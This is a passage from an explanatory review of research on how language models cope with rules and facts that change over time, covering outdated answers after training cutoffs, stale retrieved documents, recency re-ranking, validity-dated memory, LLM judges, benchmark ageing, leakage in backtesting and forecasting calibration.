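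Only about one in eight of its wrong values was outdated, while most of GPT-5's mistakes on TempoMed-Bench were outdated answers. This is probably largely because TempoMed-Bench listed the old answer as an option, whereas these models had to produce a number themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 got 71% of percentages right but only 33% of amounts in kroner, perhaps because there are fewer plausible percentages to choose from.

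A second run tested whether outdated answers become more common after a model's cutoff. Pooled over five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for values that took effect after the cutoff. But those values also had more predecessors, about eight to ten different ones instead of six, so a wrong guess was more likely to match an old value by chance. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, which could be chance.

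Nicolaysen therefore doesn't consider the effect robust. The stricter count may in turn exclude too many answers, because only 56% of all outdated answers matched the most recent old value. The test had only 115 usable answers from after the cutoffs, which is too few to settle the question.

A follow-up, Nicolaysen's *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), compared Google's open model Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, a version of it that Norway's National Library had trained further. Each model gave outdated values in 5.6% of its readable answers and got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Gemma 4 more often gave a value that took effect only after the date in the question. Only Gemma 4 did this on 31 questions, and only Borealis 2 did on 4. New rules therefore also appear in answers about old dates when the answer is a single number.

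A figure that looks outdated may instead belong to another jurisdiction. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the income limits that each US state sets for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current limit both times it was asked on 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 25. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's figure gave totals three to five times as high, but many of those answers also matched the right state's figure from an earlier year or under a different way of stating the limit. A tester therefore needs each state's full history to tell whether an answer is out of date or belongs to another state.

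Models can also struggle with old figures that are still correct. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about US companies' annual revenue from 1980 to 2022. Llama 3 70B came within 10% of the true figure for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, but also multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. The model declined to answer less often for well-known companies, so the fact that it gave a figure was weak evidence that the figure was right.

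### When the investor leaves something out

Financial advice usually depends on the person as well as the rule. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about Indian mutual funds that leave out something important. For example, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least two correct answers. Over the same three years, investors who bought directly earned 14.72% a year and those who bought through a distributor earned 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of a million.

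In one test, a lookup tool returned a single, vaguely labeled figure that wasn't the one the user had asked for. Three older models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 of 126 when they saw all the possible figures with clear labels. When asked how much new money had flowed into a type of fund, GPT-4.1 reported the change in the fund's total assets, which was 2.9 times as large. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 cases and usually pointed out the problem or asked a question. The wrong answers match the data the models received, so a check that only compares answers with that data would pass them.

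Another test involved a tax rule that changed on 23 July 2024. An investor sells fund units at a gain of 266,118 rupees, having already made 60,000 rupees from shares in the same tax year. India now taxes such gains at 12.5% above a yearly exemption of 125,000 rupees, and adds a 4% levy to the tax. The shares have used up 60,000 of the exemption, which leaves 65,000:

Tax = 1.04 × 0.125 × (266,118 − 65,000) = 26,145 rupees

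Under the old rule, the rate was 10% and the exemption was 100,000 rupees, so 40,000 would be left:

Tax = 1.04 × 0.10 × (266,118 − 40,000) = 23,516 rupees

Using the old rule makes the tax about 2,600 rupees too low. Using the current rule but forgetting the gain on the shares gives a tax of 18,345 rupees, which is 7,800 too low. In this case, missing a fact about the investor causes an error three times as large as using the outdated rule.

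GPT-4.1's training data end before the rule changed. It was wrong in all five runs when given the investor's details without the current rule, and right in all five when the prompt included the rule. In five more runs, a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, and GPT-4.1 repeated the wrong figure every time. Without the new rule in its training data, it had little basis for detecting the error. Yadav and colleagues didn't run this test on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which might have detected it.

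The second case shows that a model can have the right rule and facts and still give a wrong answer. An investor who lives abroad sells units in a debt fund, and the fund must withhold tax before paying out. GPT-4.1 gave the correct 30% rate when asked directly, but in all ten runs as an agent it quoted the payment before tax, which was 16,484 rupees too high. When the team removed the investor's country of residence from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that the investor lived in India and never mentioned the assumption.

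These small tests covered only two cases, and the team chose GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they had failed in earlier trials, so the results don't show how often models in general make these mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the missing details without prompting and were right in all 20 of their runs, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. The tax rule was also more than two years old by then, so both models could have learned it in training. Their success doesn't show how they would handle a rule that changed last month.

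## Does giving the model current documents solve the problem?

A model that reads the current rule before it answers doesn't need to have learned it in training. Supplying the correct guideline improved the care plans in the test by Bergamaschi and colleagues, and supplying statutes filtered by date helped more on German legal questions. But a search can also return the old rule, because superseded guidelines stay online, other pages still quote them, and a company's database may hold both editions.

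In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied what happens when a model that already knows the right answer reads an outdated document. The documents were genuine and had once been correct, although "poisoning" usually refers to an attack in which someone plants false documents.

### When an outdated document overturns a right answer

The benchmark contains 317 reversals that the team verified against dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one well-known legal reversal, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled the *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each question has a current answer, an outdated answer and a short document supporting each answer.

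The main measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a document:

Poisoning rate = right answers that turn wrong after the outdated document / all answers that were right without it

Giving six open models current documents corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong medical answers and made none of their right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from 51 to 86 out of 87.

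Outdated documents were often just as persuasive. With a neutral prompt, which gave only the document's year and recommendation, they overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each figure is based on just over 50 questions.

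The table gives poisoning rates by field when models were told to follow the document. The GPT-5.5 results come from a separate stress test, which seems to have used the same instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
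| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

These rates partly measure obedience, because a model that follows an outdated document when told to has done what the developer asked. The neutral prompt is therefore a fairer test of judgment. The instruction is still realistic, since developers often tell models to rely on the supplied documents to stop them from making things up. The documents are less realistic because each was a single recommendation with a year. A real guideline might include a notice that a newer edition exists, or might persuade the model more by explaining its reasoning.

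Whether retrieval helps on questions like these depends on how often it finds the current document. Let a be the model's accuracy without documents, c its accuracy with the current document and b its accuracy with an outdated one. If a share s of the retrieved documents are current, retrieval improves accuracy when

s × c + (1 − s) × b > a, which means s > (a − b)/(c − b)

Qwen2.5-7B had 51 right medical answers without documents and 86 with current ones. Outdated documents overturned 39 of the 51, leaving 12, assuming they never corrected a wrong answer. Retrieval therefore helps if more than 39/74, or 53%, of the documents are current. GPT-5.5 had 83 right answers on its own and kept only 9. Even if current documents brought it to a perfect 87, at least 95% of the documents would have to be current. The more a model already knows, the more reliable its search has to be. (For questions whose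 answers have never changed, an old document does no such harm.)

### When should the system search?

A developer could reduce the risk by searching only when the model's own answer is likely to be out of date. Many systems search when the model's confidence is low, but the small models that Elbadry and colleagues tested were about as confident in facts that had changed as in facts that hadn't.

The same study got better results with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation in which the system could check only a fifth of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for uncertainty about the answer's first token and 49% for an estimate based on how often each fact had changed before the cutoff.

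A fixed model has no information about later events, so the probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which companies using a closed model don't have. They could still estimate rates of change from a public record of past amendments.

### Can a model tell when a rule stopped applying?

A document can be right for a question about 2021 and wrong for the same question about 2025. To test whether models make this distinction, Ahmed and colleagues defined the applicability gap:

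Applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it is superseded

A perfect model scores 1. A model that treats the document the same way on both dates scores 0, whether it always follows the document or always ignores it.

The test used 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old rule ended. The model received each old document twice, with the same question, instructions and pair of possible answers. Only the date of the question changed, from a day when the rule was in force to a day when it wasn't. In two other versions, the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

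| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates only, and in 47 to 50 with an end date.

The two conditions test different abilities. A publication date doesn't show whether a rule has ended, so a model given only that date needs training data that covers the change, which these 2024 models may lack for more recent changes. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The large models' near-perfect scores therefore don't show that they can tell whether a rule still applies without being given the end date, and the small models often failed even at the comparison.

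Tests inside the two large models support this reading. When the team copied the internal activity at the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preference switched. Copying the activity at the document's date had almost no effect. The switch itself isn't surprising, because copying the activity at the first layer is nearly the same as retyping the date. A more informative result is that some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models seem to use a general mechanism for comparison, not one specific to time. Each model's test used at most 20 cases.

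If a developer knows when a rule ended, software can remove the document that contains it before the model sees it. Keeping the document and giving the model the end date is more useful when the old document may still be needed, for example in a dispute about a past tax year, or when only one paragraph of a guideline has lapsed.

Asking the model to judge a document's status is a poor substitute for an end date. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The label also did not predict how the model would answer. When a different prompt gave the model the same outdated advice and told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

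### Both versions in the same search

A search often finds the current rule and the old one together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 96,124 questions from facts that changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. They tested three open models on a sample of 10,000 questions. In the prompt, they gave the model today's date and the date of each passage, and told it to prefer the most recent information.

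The table compares two sets of three passages. Both contain the current answer, but one set includes an outdated passage where the other has a passage that is only on a similar subject. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
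| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

Putting the newest passage first helped one model and hurt another when the prompt contained only the current passage and the outdated one. Scored by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Llama 3.1 70B got 84 points with the newest passage first and 61 with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B got 8 with the newest first and 62 with the oldest first. A developer who changes the model may therefore have to change the order too.

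The outdated passages in HoH are earlier versions of the same article, so they look almost identical to the current ones. Old advice on the web is more varied, which could make it easier or harder to recognise as outdated.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ran a more controlled experiment on an agent's stored memories. Each prompt contained four numbered statements, always including the newest version of the fact, and an instruction that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one of those three with an obsolete version of the fact, its accuracy fell to 44.6%. The accuracy of the newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 errors, the models repeated the obsolete fact.

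But the "updates" in this test are invented, and the facts they replace are often still true. One question requires the model to accept that Thomas Kyd, not Beaumarchais, wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Some of the errors may therefore come partly from the model's existing knowledge, and not only from the old statement. Real rules can cause the same confusion, since a model trained before a change will have learned the old version, but a real update would usually be more plausible than the claim about Kyd.

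### Ranking newer documents first

Recency re-ranking moves newer documents up the search results before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a version that scores each document as

Score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text signals that one rule replaces another

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the database to 1 for the newest. For every question, the database held one current document and two outdated ones.

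With correct dates, re-ranking lowered poisoning rates in medicine and law by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, which left most of the problem in place. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's rate on legal questions fell from 64% to 54%, and GPT-4o's on medical questions fell from 62% to 53%. (These rates appear to cover all the questions, including those the models got wrong on their own, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) The way the formula measures recency may be one reason the rates didn't fall further. If a database covers 40 years, a document five years newer than another gains only 0.06 points, which a small difference in wording can outweigh.

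Without dates, the effect ranged from a gain of four points to a loss of about one. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, so it did worse than ordinary search. Wrong dates are a realistic danger because websites often show when a page was last edited, even if its advice is much older.

Using a language model as the re-ranker doesn't remove this danger. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial dates to passages without changing their content, and all seven models tested ranked the passages with newer dates higher. A date can strongly affect which documents a model ranks as relevant, even though the same kind of information barely helped models decide whether a rule still applied.

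Favouring new documents can also push the right one out of the search results. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine penalise older documents, the share of questions with outdated documents in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with current documents also fell, from 87% to 70%.

### Letting different facts age at different rates

A blood type never changes, while a potassium level can change within hours. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, therefore gave each type of fact its own rate of decay:

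Weight = source reliability × relevance × e^(−βt)

Here t is the age of the fact and β is the rate for facts of that type. This is the same curve that describes how fast confidence should fall after a cutoff, applied to documents instead of the model.

In records from 100 hospital patients, the best rate was 0 for diagnoses and 0.05 for laboratory results. For vital signs such as blood pressure it was only 0.001, although the paper elsewhere suggests 5.0. The fitted rates therefore seem to reflect what improved search on those records rather than how long a measurement stays true.

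The team also ran the full system on 897 questions about news, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers. Accuracy was 45.0% with ordinary search and fell to 38.1% when the system favoured the newest documents. Favouring documents close to the date the question was about raised accuracy to 48.8%, but only when the system was given that date from the answer key. When software had to extract the date from the question, accuracy was 45.9%.

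Chronofy also uses decay to limit confidence. It caps an answer's confidence at the validity of the most decayed fact the answer relies on, and requests new data if that validity is too low. If a doctor's question depended on a potassium reading from six months ago, the system would request a new blood test.

The idea is sensible, but the results don't support this version of it. The validity score was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.479, compared with 0.556 for the model's own confidence. Syed and colleagues point out that the score flagged 24.6% of the confident mistakes, but it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so it caught no more of them than flagging the same number of answers at random would.

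The cap is also too high if an answer needs several facts. If three independent facts each have a 90% chance of still being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%, but the cap would be 90%. For laws, the decay should start from the date the text was last checked rather than the date it was written, because a statute from 1985 that someone checked yesterday is as reliable as a new one.

### Storing the dates on which a rule applies

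If a system stores the dates when each fact was valid, it doesn't have to guess how quickly facts go out of date. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NuggetIndex*, split documents into single facts and stored each one with a start date, an end date and a status of active, deprecated or contested. The search considers only facts that were valid on the date of the question.

When NuggetIndex searched for answers to questions about facts that change over time, 93.1% of the retrieved facts that matched the answer key were valid on the right date, compared with 84.0% for ordinary search. A simple filter on publication dates did almost as well, at 92.1%, but found only 0.2% of the facts it should have, because a fact can stay true for years after someone writes it down. NuggetIndex found 34.3% and ordinary search found 49.7%, although the paper describes NuggetIndex's result as no loss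 of recall.

The system retires an old fact when a newer one contradicts it and has at least two independent sources. This protects against a single mistaken page. It may be too slow for law, since a new regulation can have just one official source on the day it takes effect, and the system could at first treat the regulation as disputed.

A simpler rule is to replace each old value with the new one. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on facts about software, such as version numbers. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0% to 3% with the replacement rule. Yadav's company develops the system. Each test had only 20 to 30 cases built from templates, and the later statement was always correct.

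The study also showed why similarity scores can't distinguish contradictions from paraphrases. Pairs of statements that contradicted each other had an average similarity of 0.81, and pairs that repeated the same fact in other words had 0.80. Contradictory statements can have almost the same wording, as in "The limit is £10,000" and "The limit is £12,000".

The hard part is finding out when each fact holds. *post-graph-rag* (2026) reports that text rarely states this, so its system relies mainly on the order in which documents enter the database. That works if someone loads them in order of publication, but if a clinic uploaded an old guideline after the new one, the old advice would replace the current advice.

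### Does confidence fall when the sources disagree?

Conflicting documents don't necessarily make a model less confident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured the stated confidence of two open models given a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported a wrong answer. Average confidence stayed about the same when the conflicting passages were added, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third. Adding irrelevant passages raised confidence.

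Training on about 2,000 examples improved calibration, but it also taught the model to fall back on what it had already learned when documents conflict. That rule doesn't suit outdated knowledge. If a law changed last month, the model will favor the document that describes the old law.

Results from measures based on token probabilities are more mixed. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, adding an incorrect biomedical document to correct ones lowered certainty in all six models, but average confidence fell by only 0.05 to 0.06. When the researchers added a correct document before an incorrect one, four of the six models became more certain, even though the documents now disagreed. Certainty seemed to depend on which document the model followed, not on whether the documents conflicted.

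*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) found that confidence was highest when PubMed, Google and Wikipedia led to the same verdict on a claim, and lowest when all three differed. But the study measured confidence for each source separately, so it doesn't show that a model notices a conflict between documents in the same prompt. The pattern may arise because difficult claims produce both low confidence and disagreement.

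Models could also respond to a conflict by abstaining, but in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), most of the 13 models usually chose an answer even when they lacked the information to resolve it and "Can't be answered" was an option. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a system designed to detect conflicts, abstained in 68% of the cases where it should have, compared with 8% for plain retrieval. It also lowered expected calibration error from 0.245 to 0.122.

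A model may hedge too rarely even when its hedges are informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that a Qwen model's answers were right 80% of the time when it called itself confident or certain, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it said it was unsure. But two-thirds of its answers contained no hedge, and 41% of those were wrong.

None of these experiments isolated a conflict between an old rule and its replacement. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a language model invent the contradictory passages. Researchers could test this using the 50 reversals with known end dates. They would show a model both documents, ask for an answer with a probability, and then repeat the question with the end date added. If the new rule expressly replaces the old one, the model should be as confident as if it had seen only the new one. But if two medical societies publish different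 advice a year apart, the later document doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the model should be less confident.

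## How can a test of drift stay valid while the world changes?

A test of drift compares a model's answers with an answer key, and the key goes out of date too. SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. In July 2025, the answers they found differed from the key on 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, GPT-4o mini lost marks for up-to-date answers on 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

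The 64% figure is hard to believe because it comes from BoolQ, a 2019 benchmark with only yes-or-no answers, and coin flips would disagree with its answer key only about 50% of the time. The automatic search was also wrong in about a tenth of the cases the team checked by hand. But even if the true figure is well below 24%, a fixed answer key is unsuitable for measuring drift.

Published questions can also enter the training data of later models. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on nearly the same text, but only one copy's text revealed how hundreds of forecasting questions had turned out. One document revealing the outcome of each question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents per question improved it by 0.063.

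Even a faint memory of the answer improves a model's Brier score a lot, because the score squares errors. If a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, its penalty is 0.36. If a half-remembered news story raises that forecast to 70%, the error halves and the penalty falls to a quarter, 0.09.

### Building the test from dated sources

A question that includes a date keeps its answer. "How must a German tenant object to a notice of termination?" can go out of date, but the answer for 20 February 2025 will always be the same. People usually ask the undated version, so a test needs both kinds, and software should work out the answer to the undated ones on the day of the test. A tester could build such a test in six steps:

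1. Take rules from official sources that carry dates, such as statutes and successive editions of a guideline, and save a copy of each source.
2. Record the first and last day on which each answer applied, and separately the day on which the tester entered or corrected it.
3. Pair each current answer with the one it replaced, and write questions on which the two lead to different results.
4. Add rules from the same field that haven't changed.
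5. Freeze the questions, the answers and any documents for retrieval under a version number, and never edit that version.
6. Add new changes at regular intervals as version 2, version 3 and so on, and report the score on each version separately.

Yadav points out that databases have long stored the two kinds of date in step 2 separately. Suppose a tester learns in March that a limit changed in January. The tester can see from the dates that February's answer key was wrong, rescore February's results, and avoid mistaking the correction for drift.

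Step 3 should include dates on both sides of the change. A German tenant's objection by email is invalid if sent in February 2024 and valid if sent in February 2025. Without the earlier date, a model could get full marks by always applying the newest rule it knows, a mistake many models made on old Chinese cases.

The frozen version allows fair comparisons between models released years apart, while the newest version contains the changes that models are least likely to have seen. If a new model does much better on version 1 but no better on version 3, it may have trained on version 1, or version 3 may be harder.

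### Separating ageing from difficulty

The cleanest comparison uses the same questions at two dates. Suppose a fixed model without search answers 1,000 undated questions in January. The tester scores the saved answers again with an answer key updated in June, and 60 that were right are now wrong. Ageing caused all 60 errors, because neither the questions nor the answers changed. A system with search has to answer again in June, since it may have found the new rules. Some of its answers will differ by chance, so the tester should repeat each question several times on both dates.

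Another comparison uses the same model on settled rules and recent changes, but the recent changes may be harder. Supplying the correct document, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did, shows how much of the gap remains when the model doesn't have to remember the rule. A tester can also give both sets of questions to a control model too old to know either:

Effect of ageing = tested model's fall in accuracy − control model's fall in accuracy

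By this measure, ageing accounts for 46 of the 50 points that GPT-6 Astra lost on FinCutBench. The method, called difference-in-differences, works only if harder questions would lower both models' accuracy equally. If the control model is already close to guessing, its accuracy can't fall much further, so the method overstates the effect of ageing. Zhang and Stadie saw a similar problem when they used the method to look for memorised answers. With GPT-5 as the control, they found no significant effect in an open Qwen model, but with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055 on the Brier scale.

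### Clues that give the answer away

An earlier version of Yadav's test of AI memory marked old facts with the label "[OUTDATED]". When he removed the label, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points for retrieval with a language-model re-ranker, 18 for another baseline, and 4 for his own system. The baselines had apparently been relying on the label. In his June 2026 version, the old and new statements differ only in the value that changed, and an automatic check rejects words such as "legacy" and "current".

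Some clues to which value is current are harder to remove. When the model had to answer using ordinary retrieval, it chose the old value in 15% of cases about software versions, compared with 35% to 40% in the other three sets. Yadav's explanation is that a higher version number is usually newer, so the model can guess which value is current. The sets were small, but a model could guess current benefit limits in the same way, since they usually rise.

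Removing too many clues about which fact is current can also make a test unfair. In Yadav's test, the only clue is the order in which the facts arrived. His system uses that order, but the ordinary retrieval baselines don't, so they could do no better than guess or abstain. Real guidelines have dates, and some carry a notice of withdrawal. A fair test should remove labels that the tester added and keep those in the original source. Running it again without the dates would show how much a system depends on them.

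### Can a language model check that a document is current?

Large tests often use a second language model, called a judge, to mark the answers, and companies use judges to check advice before a customer sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, from November 2026, tested whether judges notice that an answer relies on a replaced document. It used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The publisher's index records every replacement, so the key doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Each case produced four answers to judge:

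| Type | Document the answer cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old standard, after its replacement | Reject |
| Control | The new standard, on the same date | Accept |
| Date control | The old standard, before its replacement | Accept |
| Decoy | A standard that a newer one amended but didn't replace | Accept |

The three correct answers help detect judges that use shortcuts. A judge that rejects every old document catches all the faults but fails the date controls, and one that rejects any document accompanied by a newer one fails the decoys. A fault counted as caught only if the judge cited the replacement as its reason for rejecting the document.

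The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup would do the same. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

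| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with none. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't significantly help. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected none of the 48 decoys with the incomplete record alone, but 8 with the warning, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made the judges disregard the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

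This matters for advice because records of amendments are rarely complete. A developer could run the two checks separately, with software looking up the record and a judge reading only the documents, and have a person examine any disagreement. The judges probably relied partly on how similar the two documents looked, since every decoy they rejected had nearly the same title as the newer document paired with it. Their performance on statutes or clinical guidelines is unknown.

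### Questions about the future

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about something that hasn't happened. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks whether the first estimate of the UK's economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The model gives a probability, and the tester scores it against the official figure.

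Recorded outcomes need checking too. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and later look up what happened. An expert who checked 100 of the outcomes found four errors. Two had yes and no reversed, and two were for questions that should have been cancelled because the necessary data were never available.

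Waiting for events takes months, so many researchers use backtesting, in which the model forecasts events with known outcomes as if from a past date. However, information from after that date can leak in. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. One database of missile launches dated from 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned the event in question.

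On 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer, an OpenAI open model's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that leaked major information. The effect on a typical set would be smaller, because these questions were chosen for their leaks. A drift test that uses a date filter to recreate a 2023 search can leak answers in the same way. *ForecastGym* (2026) notes that date filters also drop undated pages that were available at the time. It avoids both errors by saving search results on the day of the forecast.

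The choice of questions can also leak information. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that already have an answer, including "Will the court overrule this precedent before 2036?" The answer must be yes, because a no wouldn't be certain for another ten years. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Testers can remove it by keeping only questions for which either answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

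Memorised outcomes are the hardest leak to detect. The usual check is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed why this is unreliable by scoring five leading models only on events settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier ones, though they couldn't have memorised any of the outcomes. A model's training data is more relevant to events soon after its cutoff, which makes them easier to predict. A sudden drop in performance at the cutoff is better evidence of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with related OpenAI models, but the drop wasn't clear when they compared it with other companies' models.

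### How well calibrated are the forecasts?

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Models can search 20 million news pages saved before that date. They can also search live web pages, which another model has screened for later information without seeing the question. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which instead uses live events, 1,367 of which had ended by 11 October 2025. Prophet Arena's market baseline is the probability implied by prices on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

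| Benchmark | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABench | GPT-6 Astra | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| FABench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.181 | 0.110 |
| Prophet Arena | GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Prophet Arena | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Prophet Arena | Market | 0.187 | 0.069 |

(FABench reports a rescaled score, converted here to an ordinary Brier score.)

GPT-6 Astra's ECE may be as good as this test can show. With 287 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100% would get an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE of 0.110 is well above that, although its Brier score is nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra's. Chance affects ECE much less in Prophet Arena, whose events include 72,136 yes-or-no propositions.

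GPT-6 Astra could also have learned a few of FABench's outcomes, since some of its training data date from after 1 July. The effect is probably small, because its Brier score without search was 0.209, slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.5's 0.202 and not much better than the 0.236 from always forecasting the share of questions that resolved yes.

The market baseline helps adjust for how hard the questions are, because the same event can be very uncertain a week in advance and almost settled an hour before it ends. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 is hard to interpret alone, but the market scored 0.187 on the same events, so the model did about as well as the bettors. However, Prophet Arena gave the models the market prices, so they could have started from the crowd's forecast and adjusted it. FABench blocked prediction-market sites, and its leading models still did about as well as the market on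 the 54 questions with a matching market, but only when they could search. This result is stronger evidence of independent skill, though it comes from far fewer questions.

### Does skill at forecasting carry over to advice?

Calibrated forecasts of elections or prices are weak evidence that a model will give calibrated medical or legal advice, or that it will be less confident in a superseded rule. The outcome of a forecast is clearly still open, but a drug's maximum dose is an existing fact, and a model that learned an old figure may have no indication that it is out of date.

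Forecasting benchmarks also cover different topics from high-stakes advice. Sport made up 76% of the Prophet Arena events. Models scored best on health in FABench, but the health questions are often about announced events such as drug approvals, not about which drug suits a patient. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on forecasting benchmarks carries over even to other kinds of forecasting. Wang and colleagues warn against treating FABench scores as evidence that a system is fit for high-stakes use.

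Calibration may also vary by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5 without search and found an ECE of 0.09 on geopolitics and 0.26 on sport. With only 25 questions per subject, chance could explain much of the difference. In one of their examples, a model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. An adviser who treats a proposed tax change as law makes a similar mistake.

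Forecasting overlaps with advice when a client asks whether an appeal will succeed or a rule is about to change. About a third of Bosse and colleagues' questions concern regulation, policy actions, court cases or investigations, so they are a better starting point than questions about sport.

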